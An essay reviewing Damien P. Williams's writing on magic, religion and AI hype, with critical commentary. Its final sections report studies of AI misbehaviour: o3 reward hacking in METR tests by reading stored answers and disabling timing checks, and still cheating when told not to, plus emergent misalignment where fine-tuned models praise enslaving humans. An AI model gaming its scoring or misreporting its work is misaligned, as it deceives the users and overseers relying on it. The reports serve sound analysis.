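# Damien P. Williams on AI, magic and religion: "Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic"

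## Williams's starting point: magic as a system of thought, 2008 to 2015

Damien P. Williams is a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte who studies how human beliefs, including religious and magical ones, become part of technology. Williams argues that ideas from magic and religion shape how people imagine, build and sell artificial intelligence (AI), and that hiding how AI systems work helps their sellers and harms the people who have to live with the results. Williams makes this argument most compactly in *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic*, a short 2023 essay in the journal *American Religion*, adapted from Williams's 2022 doctoral dissertation. Both works build on Williams's 2008 master's thesis, which is about magic and does not discuss AI.

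The argument contains three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that concealment helps hype, meaning claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and benefit those who sell it. The second is that religious ideas influence what developers try to build. The third is that people who cannot see how a system works come to believe in it much as they might believe in magic or a god. Williams argues mainly for the first two, and touches on the third without testing it, which is a task for psychologists.

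Williams earned a first degree in philosophy at Georgia State University in 2005 and a master's in philosophy and religious studies there in 2008, with a focus that Williams's *Curriculum Vitae* describes as "occult theory and method". After some years of teaching and independent research, Williams moved into science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape science and technology and are shaped by them. Williams earned a doctorate in the field at Virginia Tech in 2022 and began the post at Charlotte, in philosophy and data science, that August. A Virginia Tech profile, *Damien Patrick Williams*, describes the research as a study of how human values and perspectives become part of technical systems, and lists religious beliefs among the influences on algorithms and machine intelligence. Williams had already examined how a set of beliefs orders the world for the people who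 hold it in the master's thesis.

### Clarke's adage and Frazer's ladder

The title of the 2023 essay plays on the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's saying, quoted in Plutopia News Network's *Shira Chess*, the page for an interview about the occult in internet culture, as "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." Clarke's point is that someone with no idea how a device works cannot tell from watching it whether a mechanism or a spell produces the effect. The Spectator Australia illustrates the saying with Pacific Islanders who watched an atomic explosion and had no way to explain it scientifically, and suggests that AI may now be putting educated Westerners in a similar position. On this reading, people turn to magic to explain what they don't understand. Williams set out in 2008 to overturn that view.

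The idea of magic as a system of thought has a long history in anthropology. In *The Golden Bough*, first published in 1890, James George Frazer explained magic as a mistaken theory of cause and effect. He used the general term "sympathetic magic" for the belief that things can act on one another through a hidden connection, either similarity or contagion. A magician relying on similarity believes that a thing affects whatever it resembles, and so harms a figure made in an enemy's likeness to hurt the enemy. A magician relying on contagion believes that a thing affects whatever it once touched, and so can use the enemy's belongings instead. (Williams's thesis uses "sympathy" for similarity alone.) A rain ceremony can draw on both, as when participants drink water saved from the last rain and spit it on the ground. The water looks like rain as it falls, and it has been in contact with the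 sky they hope to influence.

Frazer also ranked magic, religion and science as ways of thinking, from lowest to highest. In his account, magicians try to control causes and effects directly, religious believers try to fit in with an order they do not control, and scientists succeed at what magicians attempted. He considered magic and religion understandable mistakes.

### The charges against magic

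In *A Description of the Natural Place of Magic*, Williams (2008) takes most of the case against magic from *Philosophy of Science and the Occult*, a 1982 anthology edited by the philosopher Patrick Grim. In the anthology, "occult" covers magic, astrology, alchemy, parapsychology and UFOs. Williams sorts the objections into two charges, that such beliefs are irrational and that they are unnatural.

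Karl Popper's criticism of astrology is the best-known version of the charge of irrationality. For Popper, a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it, and a good theory rules out a great deal. Confirmations are easy to find if one looks for them, so they count only when they come from a prediction that could have failed. Popper thought astrologers made no such predictions, because they could fit any event into their scheme. Thomas Kuhn looked instead at the puzzles scientists solve in their daily work, as they refine their measurements and calculations and work out how the parts of a theory bear on one another. In Williams's summary of Kuhn, a practice without such work is not rational.

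The philosopher Edward James agrees that astrology is irrational but thinks that these arguments fail to show it. He points out that astrologers do respond to failure. If the horoscopes of people in Hiroshima promised health and good fortune in 1945, an astrologer could say that the city's horoscope overrode them, which James calls subsumption. This would not have satisfied Popper, because the rule can rescue any prediction after the event. James makes a stronger point when he says that nobody tries to falsify a whole discipline, since physicists refute particular laws without abandoning physics.

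James next raises three problems with what astrologers believe. The signs slip backward by one place every 2,140 years, no astrologer explains how stars influence lives, and the predictions are false when judged statistically. Williams argues that even these problems do not make astrology irrational, because they show only that people can interpret the data in several ways, which is also true in the sciences. This reply does not adequately address the false predictions, which are a different kind of problem from ambiguous data and are discussed again below.

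James finally faults astrologers for bad reasoning. They borrow the authority of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, draw arbitrary limits around their own rules and read meaning into coincidences. They also neglect their best evidence. When Michel Gauquelin reported a correlation between people's times of birth and their occupations, astrologers took it as proof that astrology works and did not look further.

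The charge of unnaturalness comes from Antony Flew, who wrote about parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as telepathy and foreknowledge. Flew complained that its researchers had no repeatable demonstration and no plausible theory, and could define their subject only by what it was not. Foreknowledge would also require an effect to come before its cause. This last objection is serious for prophecy but does not apply to the rain ceremony, where the rite comes before the rain it is supposed to bring. Flew's demand for a repeatable result does apply to the ceremony.

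### Magic judged by its own rules

Williams replies that the critics assume what they need to prove. If "rational" means "passes the tests of science", magic is irrational by definition, and nobody learns anything about magic from calling it irrational. Williams draws on four writers in the thesis to look for other tests.

Antoine Faivre, a historian of Western esotericism, writes that in the Renaissance, magic and science were closely related ways of explaining and predicting nature. Magic rested on "correspondences", hidden likenesses that tied visible things to each other and to invisible ones. Ariel Glucklich studied magical practice in Banaras, India, where most practitioners do not regard what they do as supernatural. They treat a ritual roughly as a driver treats an ignition key, expecting the car to start when the key turns without thinking about the steps in between. Glucklich also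 points to research on how mental states affect the immune system, which might explain how a healing ritual could physically work. Williams takes from Frazer, the sceptic, the observation that magic has principles of cause and effect and that its practitioners adjust what they do when it fails.

Carl Jung matters most to Williams's starting point. Williams reads him as saying that an experience is neither true nor false, and that the useful question is what it does for the person who has it. If someone suffers from ghosts, Jung expected the remedy that person's own tradition prescribes for getting rid of them to work better and last longer than trying to persuade the person that ghosts do not exist.

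Williams draws on these materials to describe magic as a scheme that uses language, emotion, observation and personal experience to change how the magician and those around her perceive the world. (Williams's 2022 dissertation would turn this into a definition based on symbols, emotion and ritual.) Such a scheme should be judged by its own rules, its consistency and its usefulness to the people who live with it, because different questions need different kinds of answer. For example, someone who asks why a building burned down wants to hear about the bad wiring, not a complete and accurate account of the excited molecules.

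The thesis is less convincing when it goes on to widen "nature" to mean everything that exists, so that nothing real could count as supernatural. This broader definition doesn't answer the critics, who accept that rain ceremonies take place in the natural world but doubt that they bring rain.

### The failed rite and the failed forecast

The extent of Williams's defence of magic depends on a comparison with meteorology. When a rain ceremony fails, those who performed it conclude that somebody did something wrong. A meteorologist who forecasts rain before a week of sunshine does not abandon meteorology either, but assumes that some information was missing and tries to improve the theory. For Williams, asking a magician to give up magic because of a failure would be like asking a quantum physicist to give up quantum physics for the same reason.

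This correctly answers anyone who would discard a practice after one miss. But people judge forecasters by their record over many forecasts, which anyone can check against the weather. In an invented example, a town gets rain on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster names 30 days as wet and is right about 24 of them, or 80 percent, where picking days at random would give about 30 percent. The townspeople hold a rain ceremony on 30 days, and rain follows on 9, or 30 percent, the same as chance. Even if they can explain all 21 failures by rules that everyone in the town knows and applies fairly, the ceremony makes no visible difference to the rain.

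"Consistency" has two meanings in the thesis. One is that explanations agree with one another, which gives a practice rules that people can learn, teach and get wrong. That is enough to refute the idea that magic is childish confusion. The other is that the same action brings the same outcome, and only a count of outcomes, including failures, can establish that.

Williams does ask for consistent results from consistent inputs, which sounds like the stricter test. But the inputs include time, place, the state of the natural world, the psychology of the practitioner and the beliefs of the surrounding group, and Williams holds that results will be consistent if one accounts for all of them. With so many inputs, hardly any two performances are alike, and a practitioner can blame every failure on some condition that nobody noticed. This is Popper's complaint again, and the horoscope of Hiroshima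 is a fair example of it. A meteorologist can also blame missing information, but that excuse can be tested. If the missing piece was humidity at some altitude, measuring it should improve the next hundred forecasts, and if they do not improve, the excuse was a bad one. Kuhn had something like this in mind when he wrote about puzzles.

A better defence comes from Williams's insistence that magic and science are not identical, which limits the whole argument. Scientists seek shared, measurable descriptions, while magic largely concerns meaning and how the world feels from within, though Williams finds objective and subjective elements in both. Holding magic to purely scientific standards would be like making a psychopharmacologist follow the rules of the sonnet. On this view, trouble starts when people claim that one system is enough for every context.

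On this view, the ceremony's results are its effects on the participants. It may steady them through a drought or change what they do the next morning. Researchers could check such effects, though the thesis reports no study of them. But this defence undermines the comparison with the failed forecast, which holds only if the ceremony is meant to produce rain. In that case, measuring rainfall is a fair test, and the thesis leaves room for it by allowing people to compare the results of different systems. Practices can follow strict rules and change how people act, yet still be wrong about the weather. The same caution applies to the 2023 essay's description of both magic and AI as internally consistent systems.

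### From the thesis to "Under Its Spell"

Over the next seven years Williams brought an interest in magic and religion to audiences concerned with machines. In July 2012 Williams gave a paper at the Machine Question Symposium, a meeting on AI, ethics and moral responsibility. Over lunch, a group was discussing how to teach ethics to machines when somebody asked, as a joke, whether they wanted to teach robots Zen. The group went quiet, and then someone said yes. Williams remembers this as one of the most clarifying moments since high school, because asking how to program Zen exposed assumptions about what "machine ethics" was supposed to mean. In December 2014 Williams gave a talk on "Digital Demigods and Electronic Angels" at Magick Codes, an event organised by Ingrid Burrington.

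Burrington and Williams then shared a panel in April 2015 with Deb Chachra, Melissa Gira Grant and Karen Gregory, titled "Under Its Spell: Magic, Machines, and Metaphors". It was part of Theorizing the Web, an annual conference on the internet and society, held that year in New York. Nathan Jurgenson, one of the conference's founders, told the curator Marina Chao in the interview *Nathan Jurgenson and PJ Rey* that interest in algorithms had spiked at the 2015 meeting. Williams noticed the spike too, writing on the blog A Future Worth Thinking About that the other talks had converged with questions about "systematized bias and algorithmic intelligence". Williams promised to start a conversation the next day about biased algorithmic systems of control.

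## The 2022 dissertation: from a theory of magic to a theory of AI

In 2016 the political theorist Langdon Winner and five other scholars, in quick succession, advised Williams to bring this independent research into science and technology studies. Williams did, and the resulting dissertation, *Belief, Values, Bias, and Agency* (2022), describes the frustrations of the work. Early on, programmers were sceptical or hostile when anyone suggested that human beliefs could affect something as "objective" as data, code and mathematics. By 2022 almost everyone had heard of algorithmic bias, but Williams, who writes in the dissertation as a queer, neurodivergent Black man, kept having the same conversation even with sympathetic colleagues, who agreed that engineers build their values into AI but did not accept that religious and magical beliefs mattered too.

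Williams insists that these beliefs are more than metaphors for technology. To support that claim, he needs a definition of magic under which an engineer or an advertiser could be practising it.

### Two definitions of magic

Williams begins by defining magic as any system of belief, practice and interaction in which a mortal agent changes the world through "non-standard" cause and effect. A rain ceremony and a spell cast on hairs from somebody's brush both fit this definition. A few pages later, Williams offers a looser one, in which magic is the ability of symbols, evocations and emotions to "do work in the world" through causes that are only "potentially" non-standard. The argument about AI depends on this second definition, which doesn't require a mortal agent and allows the causes to be ordinary.

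Williams reasons that someone can change how an audience sees a thing by repeating certain words, images or actions until the audience associates them with a desired outcome. People who see the thing differently also use it differently. If enough people do this with enough conviction, he says, reality has in effect changed.

Advertisers work this way when they use colours, the mood of a crowd and associations between images to change what people want, and so what they value and do. Williams quotes Jedediah Walls of Chicago AdBusters, whose study of the occult led him to a degree in marketing, which he calls "just magick by another name". Politicians do it by renaming things. "Estate tax" becomes "death tax", and "terror suspects" become "enemy combatants". With repetition, people forget the old term and whatever they associated with it. The tax is the same under either name, but a voter who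 pictures a funeral may feel differently about it from one who pictures a mansion.

None of this requires anything supernatural. Williams retells a joke by the magician Aleister Crowley, in which a man on a train is taking a mongoose in a box to his brother, a drunk who sees snakes everywhere. When a fellow passenger objects that the snakes are imaginary, the man replies that the mongoose is too. The joke illustrates Jung's advice, cited in the 2008 thesis, to treat an experience on its own terms. According to Williams, advertisers and politicians can also create imaginary things that people experience as real.

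The dissertation treats magic and religion as "disparate but connected" types of belief. Earlier scholars tried to keep the two apart, and Benussi's encyclopedia entry *Magic* (2019) traces the separation partly to the Protestant background of early anthropologists, who classed prayers as religion and spells as magic. Williams points out that transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, looks like magic to many magicians. Many people who practise magic consider it their religion, and religious writers have called rival priests "sorcerers" to discredit them. Williams also accepts that plenty of people on each side feel they are doing something different from the other.

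### Whether the word is worth keeping

The historian of religion Jonathan Z. Smith thought scholars should stop using "magic" as a theoretical term. In *Trading Places* (1995), he argued that they have more exact terms for everything they call magical, such as healing, divining and cursing. He claimed they could switch to these terms "with no cognitive loss" (quoted in Sanzo, *Deconstructing the Deconstructionists*). He also complained that the word has no content of its own and only names what religion and science are not (Fanger, *Magic*). According to Durdin in *When No "Magic" Dwells*, Smith thought scholars could keep using "religion" but should do so with more self-awareness.

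Williams, who cites three of Smith's books, concedes that the parts of magic also appear under other headings, but replies that no other term combines them. Without the word "magic", Williams could not as easily discuss how hidden links between belief, emotion, ritual and authority affect people, or describe people's awe of AI and their readiness to believe that nobody can decipher it. Sanzo, who studies antiquity, also accepts most of the criticisms of the word but wants to keep it because the substitutes are no better. For example, two scholars who proposed "ritual power" instead still limited their collection of ancient texts to objects that others had already called magical.

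Smith's test can be applied to Williams's own examples. The account of the death tax loses nothing if "framing" replaces "magic". The renaming involves hidden influence and much repetition, but hardly any awe. "Magic" is more useful where all three occur together, as when a company unveils a machine with great ceremony, keeps its workings secret and invites the audience to marvel, which "marketing" doesn't quite cover. Williams's reply therefore justifies the word in only some of the cases Williams applies it to.

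Williams's looser definition of magic can include advertising, politics, psychology and the arts, and the last chapter adds that "advanced" Western societies still believe in magic but call it other things. A definition this broad may not distinguish magic from anything else. Benussi's working definition is narrower, covering only attempts to manipulate invisible agencies or energies "not recognised by science", which excludes most advertising. Williams answers that the looser definition is "necessarily broad", and that its breadth lets it unsettle categories people take for granted.

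This defence is right that a narrow definition can preserve Frazer's ranking of magic below science by ensuring that only other people do magic, while a broad one makes Western readers look at their own habits. But the broad definition has little further use for them, because if a wedding vow, a tax slogan and a product launch are all magic, calling the launch magic does not show whether it was misleading. Finding that out requires asking who hid what, and whether the people affected knew and agreed. Williams asks these questions, but they would be the same without the word "magic".

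### Myth and unproved belief

For Williams, a myth is an "animating narrative" that gives a culture its rules and meaning, and calling something a myth does not imply that it is false. National ideals such as freedom, justice and democracy are myths in this sense, and they have great power over people, either in spite of their vagueness or because of it. Engineers have myths too, and Williams uses Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for the shared ideas that influence what people try to build. He argues that stories from the play *R.U.R.* to *Star Trek* and *The Terminator* have shaped what engineers think intelligent machines are for.

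The foreword explains how beliefs of this kind become a means of control. All knowledge, including science, rests on something nobody has proved, and anyone who keeps asking for reasons eventually reaches what Williams calls "a circular argument labeled 'Because.'" People still manage well enough and make good predictions. But many are terrified of admitting that their knowledge rests on something unproved, so they do not examine the rituals and symbols that influence them. Those who understand this can take advantage of the rest by declaring some kinds of knowledge invalid or some experts untrustworthy, and by playing on the emotions that people already attach to words and ideas.

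Philosophers have long argued over where justification ends, and one can agree with Williams about this while thinking, as Williams does, that some beliefs are far better supported than others. People form expectations, make predictions and set aside results that don't fit as outliers, and this habit produces both replicable science and conspiracy theories. The difference is whether people can notice what they are doing and adjust it, which is a sound criterion.

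The rest of the argument is psychology, and Williams offers little evidence for it. Williams calls the dissertation "a work of theoretical synthesis" and measures none of the effects it describes. Manipulators may not need special insight into the foundations of knowledge. An advertiser, for example, can show two slogans to two groups of customers and keep the one that sells more. Admitting to unproved beliefs may not protect anyone either, since a conspiracy theorist may more easily win over a person who has decided that science is just another faith.

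Williams also holds that people's refusal to confront these beliefs is what allows both prejudice in algorithms and the hype around them. This refusal may contribute, but one of Williams's own examples, software that sorts job applications, learns prejudice from human recruiters' past decisions and would do so whatever its makers believed about magic.

### The singularity and the perfected human

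Religious ideas are easiest to see in transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology, and in many transhumanists' hope for a "singularity", when machine intelligence far exceeds our own. Williams describes the singularity as computing power so vast that it fills the universe and amounts to a "digital and technological godhead". The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who remarked to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a point beyond which nothing would be the same. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. Ray Kurzweil and others later combined the two ideas and, in Williams's view, turned Moore's observation into a self-fulfilling prophecy.

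Williams compares this with two religious hopes: recovering the perfection that humans lost in the Fall from Eden, and evolving by their own efforts into something divine. Alchemists had a similar aim when they tried to purify and perfect the human soul. Donna Haraway, the theorist who made the cyborg a feminist figure, wanted to ignore stories of the Fall because they mourn a state that never existed, but Williams replies that transhumanists are trying to build that state.

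The plan to upload minds to computers also has religious roots. It assumes that a mind can leave its body, as René Descartes, a Catholic, believed the soul could. Williams calls uploading "ensoulment" with extra steps. In a satirical dialogue, Williams has technology companies laugh at the word "souls" and then announce that they are working on uploading minds into an eternal digital universe. Many supporters of uploading would reject the comparison, because they think of a mind as a pattern that brain tissue happens to carry out and a computer could too, which requires no immaterial soul. But they share Descartes's assumption that the particular body is unimportant, which is what Williams mainly criticizes.

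The resemblance to religion proves more in some cases than in others. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer, founded a church of AI, since closed, so at least one developer's religious aims were explicit. For others, the evidence is mostly the resemblance itself, and any story in which everything changes at once will look like the Last Judgement, wherever it came from. The resemblance also doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, because how fast machines are improving has to be measured.

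The most serious charge is that transhumanism continues eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Williams reproduces a 1923 drawing of eugenics as a tree, with the slogan "Eugenics is the self direction of human evolution", which is close to something a transhumanist could say today. For the history, Williams relies on Joshua Earle, who traces a line from animal breeding through forced sterilisation to the dream of unlimited bodily modification. This history includes the "Better Baby" and "Fitter Family" contests at American state fairs. Williams sees all of these as connected by the belief that there is a "right kind" of human. The dissertation only sketches this history, and Williams says that the full version is beyond its scope.

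Transhumanists can reply that eugenicists used force, whereas transhumanists want adults to choose for themselves. That is a large moral difference, but Williams's criticism still applies to some devices that nobody is forced to use. For example, designers who think of disabled people as broken build exoskeletons to get them standing, often without asking whether they want to stand. The philosopher of technology Ashley Shew calls this attitude "technoableism".

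### Who should design AI

Williams's remedy is to stop embedding "AI" in society until its developers consistently work from the perspectives of disabled and otherwise marginalised people. It is unclear how anyone would know that this condition had been met. Williams puts "AI" in quotation marks because the term lumps together many different tools, and because anything that can really think is not thinking falsely.

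To show what developers are missing, Williams lists questions about everyday life that different groups answer from experience. One is "What do you do when a police officer pulls you over?" Black parents in America teach their children how to behave then, because a mistake can be fatal. Someone who grew up with those lessons may see sooner what could go wrong with software that predicts crime. Another question is "If you are able to stand, for how long?" People who plan their day around the answer notice barriers that others miss. They might have thought to test for a failure Williams reports, in which some driverless car systems did not recognise wheelchair users as people.

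In 2017 Williams attended workshops on machine consciousness held by the research company SRI International. Of the 46 people there, 12 were women and six were people of colour. One attendee was hard of hearing and had no sign interpreter, and nobody used a wheelchair. The experts also did not agree on a definition of what they were trying to build.

Williams does not think it is enough to use marginalised people as sources of data. In the early years of spaceflight, NASA studied weightlessness and disorientation with the help of 11 deaf men from Gallaudet University, whose inner ears worked differently from those of hearing people. Williams notes that no deaf person had become an astronaut as of 2022.

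In the last chapter, Williams therefore argues for giving marginalised experts authority. Companies should appoint them to senior posts from which they advise the board of directors, because management can ignore or fire an internal ethics board. Governments should put them on regulatory commissions and give their guidance legal weight. Williams also wants companies to reveal how their algorithms work, explain them in terms the public can understand and answer for the harm they do, since disclosure achieves little if nobody can force a change. Some tools should be delayed until people have reckoned with the consequences, others should be scrapped, and the most harmful platforms may need to be broken up. Engineers should learn more about ethics than "how to not get sued", and they should learn it from the humanities and social sciences.

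Regulators can enforce such demands, as the US Federal Trade Commission's settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, shows. The company had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission, and it had to pay, delete the data and dismantle the algorithms involved. The commission did this without a theory of magic, and most of Williams's proposals could also be defended without one.

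Giving authority to marginalised people does not settle what to do when they disagree. Williams accepts that some will not want to take part, and that others will favour facial recognition or predictive policing. Williams draws on the educator Paulo Freire to suggest that oppressed people sometimes adopt their oppressors' outlook because it makes them feel safer or more powerful. That may be true of some, but designers could also use it as an excuse to discount any marginalised person whose opinion they dislike. If one resident of a street fears the police and another fears burglars, both may be speaking from experience, and a regulator would still have to decide whether to allow facial recognition cameras there.

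## The 2023 essay: angels, djinn and a curse

Williams condensed the first chapter of the dissertation into *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic*. According to Williams's citation, it takes up seven pages of *American Religion*, volume 5, number 1. In *My new article is out now!* (2024), Beth Singler, an anthropologist with an article in the same issue, called it a special issue with other pieces on religion and AI. Williams kept the dissertation's stories and its charge against AI companies but left out its definition of magic and most of its examples, so readers of the essay alone have to infer what Williams means by "magic".

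### From angels to djinn

Williams starts by saying that AI researchers have wanted since the 1940s to build a machine that thinks like a human mind. In Williams's account, they equated thinking with impartial intellect and considered bodies, emotions and social life unimportant. The machines they imagined were like angels, messengers of pure reason that move at the speed of light and carry out their makers' will.

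Some of the history behind this account is shaky. In the essay, Williams dates a rift within "Dartmouth's 'AI' research team" to the 1960s, but in the dissertation Williams has the field splitting into camps in the 1950s. The 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name brought together people from several institutions, not a single team. The dates need not conflict, because researchers were arguing about whether to imitate the brain's networks of neurons in the 1950s and still were in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a famous critique of simple networks.

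The two descriptions of the camps are harder to reconcile. The dissertation puts computing in the same camp as cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, while the other camp imitates neurons. The essay puts computing in the second camp, which designs digital computers to emulate brains, while the first works on feedback. Williams's argument relies only on the point that both camps ignored bodies and feelings. For this, Williams draws on the psychologist Elizabeth Wilson, who also argues that engineers' emotions influenced their work even when they thought they were being objective. That influence is one reason Williams thinks the attempt to build a purely rational mind was bound to fail.

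The systems researchers actually built remind Williams more of djinn. In Islamic tradition, djinn are shape-changing beings of smokeless fire, and people can trap them and make them grant wishes. In some Jewish, Christian and Islamic stories, King Solomon received a ring and secret names of God, which gave him power over spirits. One of these was Asmodai, the king of the demons or, in some versions, of the djinn. Asmodai was too pious to disobey a name of God, so Solomon combined God's names with Asmodai's own to make seals that the spirit could not break.

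Williams suggests that djinn, as beings made of passion and fire, understand desire better than humans do and grant each wish as fully as they would for themselves. On this reading, wishes go wrong because the people who made them had not thought them through, not because djinn twist them to take revenge on their captors, as some people believe. The djinni may not even see how anyone could fail to know their own desires. Williams asserts this explanation outright in the dissertation but poses it as a question in the essay, with the reservation that a djinni may mean no harm only at first, or only if its captor has promised to free it.

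Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had warned decades earlier about machines that grant wishes literally. One of his examples was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* cites Wiener to show that the concern is old, and counts a system as misaligned if it reaches its goal in a harmful or socially unacceptable way.

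Williams does not mention Wiener in the essay, and their warnings differ. The couple in the story did not want their son to die, but their wish did not rule it out. Williams is more concerned with harm that was part of the wish from the start. If a company has favoured men for years and asks for software that picks the kind of people it usually hires, the software will do as asked and favour men too, though the company may be shocked by the result.

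### Power without responsibility

Williams also discusses the name "artificial intelligence", which contains assumptions about what intelligence is and who can have it, although there are no agreed criteria. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology announced that it would stop using the term, along with "machine learning", because such words often mislead the public. Williams calls this kind of hiding "occultation", after the older sense of "occult" as hidden.

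Williams argues that the vague vocabulary helps companies sell their systems, and that even people who think they are criticising AI end up repeating the companies' grand claims. The hype lets AI's promoters claim they have built something very powerful while denying responsibility for it or control over it. They treat the data as objective and the system's powers as almost indescribable.

Suppose a bank advertises its software as a better judge than any loan officer, and the software turns down a loan applicant. When the applicant complains, the bank says that the data are objective and that the system is too complex for anyone to explain. The applicant has nobody to argue with, and Williams points out that the people most often subject to such systems are already marginalised.

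Williams states this claim in a few sentences and names no company that has said both things about the same system. The claim also conflates responsibility with control. A developer who says that nobody can fully control a system may be telling the truth, but would then be more to blame for selling it.

### Two kinds of silence, and a curse

Williams's support for openness has limits, because "not all occultations are created equal". Some magicians keep silent by choice, following an old motto: to know, to will, to dare and to remain silent. Others have kept silent because speaking could bring forced conversion, torture or death. In the dissertation, Williams cites the African and Jewish diasporas and Indigenous peoples, and asks what it means for a scholar to uncover practices whose followers survived by staying hidden.

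Companies that hide the aims of their systems have much less to fear than a persecuted congregation, whose members may be in danger if outsiders learn how they worship. A bank that reveals how it scores applicants risks embarrassment, some lost business and perhaps a lawsuit, while its silence harms the applicants. On this view, secrecy is acceptable when it protects people from those with power over them, but suspect when it lets the powerful avoid answering for what they do. Williams wants designers to learn from the hidden experience of marginalised people, but the distinction implies that those people should decide how much of it to share. The essay does not consider companies with a better reason for secrecy, such as keeping criminals from learning how to get around their safeguards.

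Williams also complains that too many comparisons between AI and magic either exaggerate what AI can do or excuse what companies want to hide. Both uses treat magic as something nobody can explain. For Williams, magic and AI are both internally consistent systems whose rules may look opaque to outsiders, so a comparison that only calls them mysterious misunderstands both. This is a fair criticism of a salesman who calls a product magical. But "opaque to outsiders" implies that insiders understand the rules, and with trained AI systems they often don't. The people who build these systems choose the goals and data but may still be unable to explain how a system arrives at a particular answer.

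Williams then writes that the magic of AI works on people "without our input, without our knowledge, and without our consent", and that binding magic performed on someone against their will is a curse. The owners of the machines now bind everyone else, as Solomon bound the djinn to make it serve him.

Williams never explains the essay's title or mentions Arthur C. Clarke in the text. The dissertation has a section with almost the same title, in which Williams discusses Clarke's adage about advanced technology. People often take the adage to mean that magic is primitive technology, but Williams prefers the view of Joshua Madara, a practising magician, that magic and technology are related ways of looking at the same practices. The title replaces "advanced technology" with "transparent magic" and leaves the sentence unfinished. One plausible inference is that magic no longer has the same hold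 on people who can see through it. They could recognise what someone was doing to them and accept or refuse it, which they cannot do with a curse they know nothing about. Williams also doesn't explain the heading of the essay's last part, "By all his engines". It comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where the architect Mulciber falls from heaven and none of his engines can save him.

### A reward for goblins

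In that last part, Williams returns to the djinn and suggests that although AI systems often seem not to do what people made them for, "perhaps they do it too well." The dissertation cites Janelle Shane, a researcher who collects examples of neural networks that surprise people by doing what they were trained to do. A more recent example of this behavior involves goblins.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Its use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of the model GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, meant to be playful and wise, which produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin". The company had trained this personality with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system grades a model's answers and training makes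 the high-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI had unintentionally used a scoring system that gave higher scores to answers with creatures in them. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problems.

This is close to Williams's djinni. OpenAI wanted playfulness, and it got goblins because it rewarded them by mistake. But unlike Williams's wisher, who fails to understand their own desires, OpenAI knew what it wanted and specified it incorrectly in the scoring system.

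OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but creature words became more common at nearly the same relative rate in answers without it. The company thinks later training reinforced the habit, because it reused some of the model's own answers as examples to learn from. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and also mentioned goblins often. The company resorted to a written instruction to limit them in its coding tool. The episode also supports the objection about insiders, since OpenAI's staff needed months to find the cause.

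A case from 2025 fits the djinn story less well. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer where the scoring system had stored it and returned it. It also switched off part of the timing mechanism, so the program appeared to take almost no time. Williams's djinni might not see how a misunderstanding was possible, but when METR asked o3 whether this plan was what the user intended, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

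METR contrasts this with an earlier system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and had no general knowledge of what its designers meant the game to be. That system resembles the djinni more closely. METR's evidence about o3 is more mixed than the ten answers suggest, because on some other tasks the model reliably described its shortcuts as what the user wanted. Its statements afterwards may also be unreliable evidence of what caused the behaviour.

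More important for Williams's argument, clearer wishes hardly helped. On another task, METR added instructions to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, and o3 still cheated in most runs. It cheated in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. In the old stories, a more careful wish might have saved the wisher. METR thinks that models learn to cheat in training because cheating earns high scores. If so, the wish that matters most is the developer's, made long before the user types anything. This weakens the comparison with djinn but strengthens Williams's case that companies should answer for what their systems do.

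### "Exactly what we've taught them"

Before the essay's final question, Williams lists stories about nonhuman minds, meant to show that people have always wanted to bind such minds to their will. The modern ones are about Anthony Levandowski's abandoned church of AI; Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes people who did not help create it; and an engineer who, according to Williams, lost a job for saying that an AI had a "soul" while the same company's vice-president of AI was praising its potential for "human-like consciousness".

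These cases show that some people in technology think in religious terms, though a few examples cannot show how many do. They also fit Williams's conclusion badly. A church of AI and the Basilisk both place the machine above humans, as a god to worship or fear, whereas Solomon's djinni is a servant. The dissertation treats machine gods as a separate strain of the imagination, but the essay drops that distinction. The engineer's case illustrates a different point, that using the word "soul" could end someone's career at a company that got good publicity from talk of "consciousness".

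Williams closes the essay by asking why people are surprised when human-made systems do "exactly what we've taught them". Williams is thinking mainly of prejudice, and the question is a good one there because software that learns from biased decisions will usually repeat them. But several recent experiments conflict with the broader claim that trained systems do exactly what they were taught.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also began to answer questions unrelated to code by saying that AIs should enslave humans, giving harmful advice or praising Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its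 answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 percent.

Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code instead, or when they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example for teaching purposes. They suspect that the model responds to the apparent intention behind the code. The same 6,000 examples could equally have taught the model only to write bad code, as the researchers had expected. A defender of Williams could say that they taught the model to harm people who trusted it and that it applied the lesson too broadly, but that is much easier to say after the experiment.

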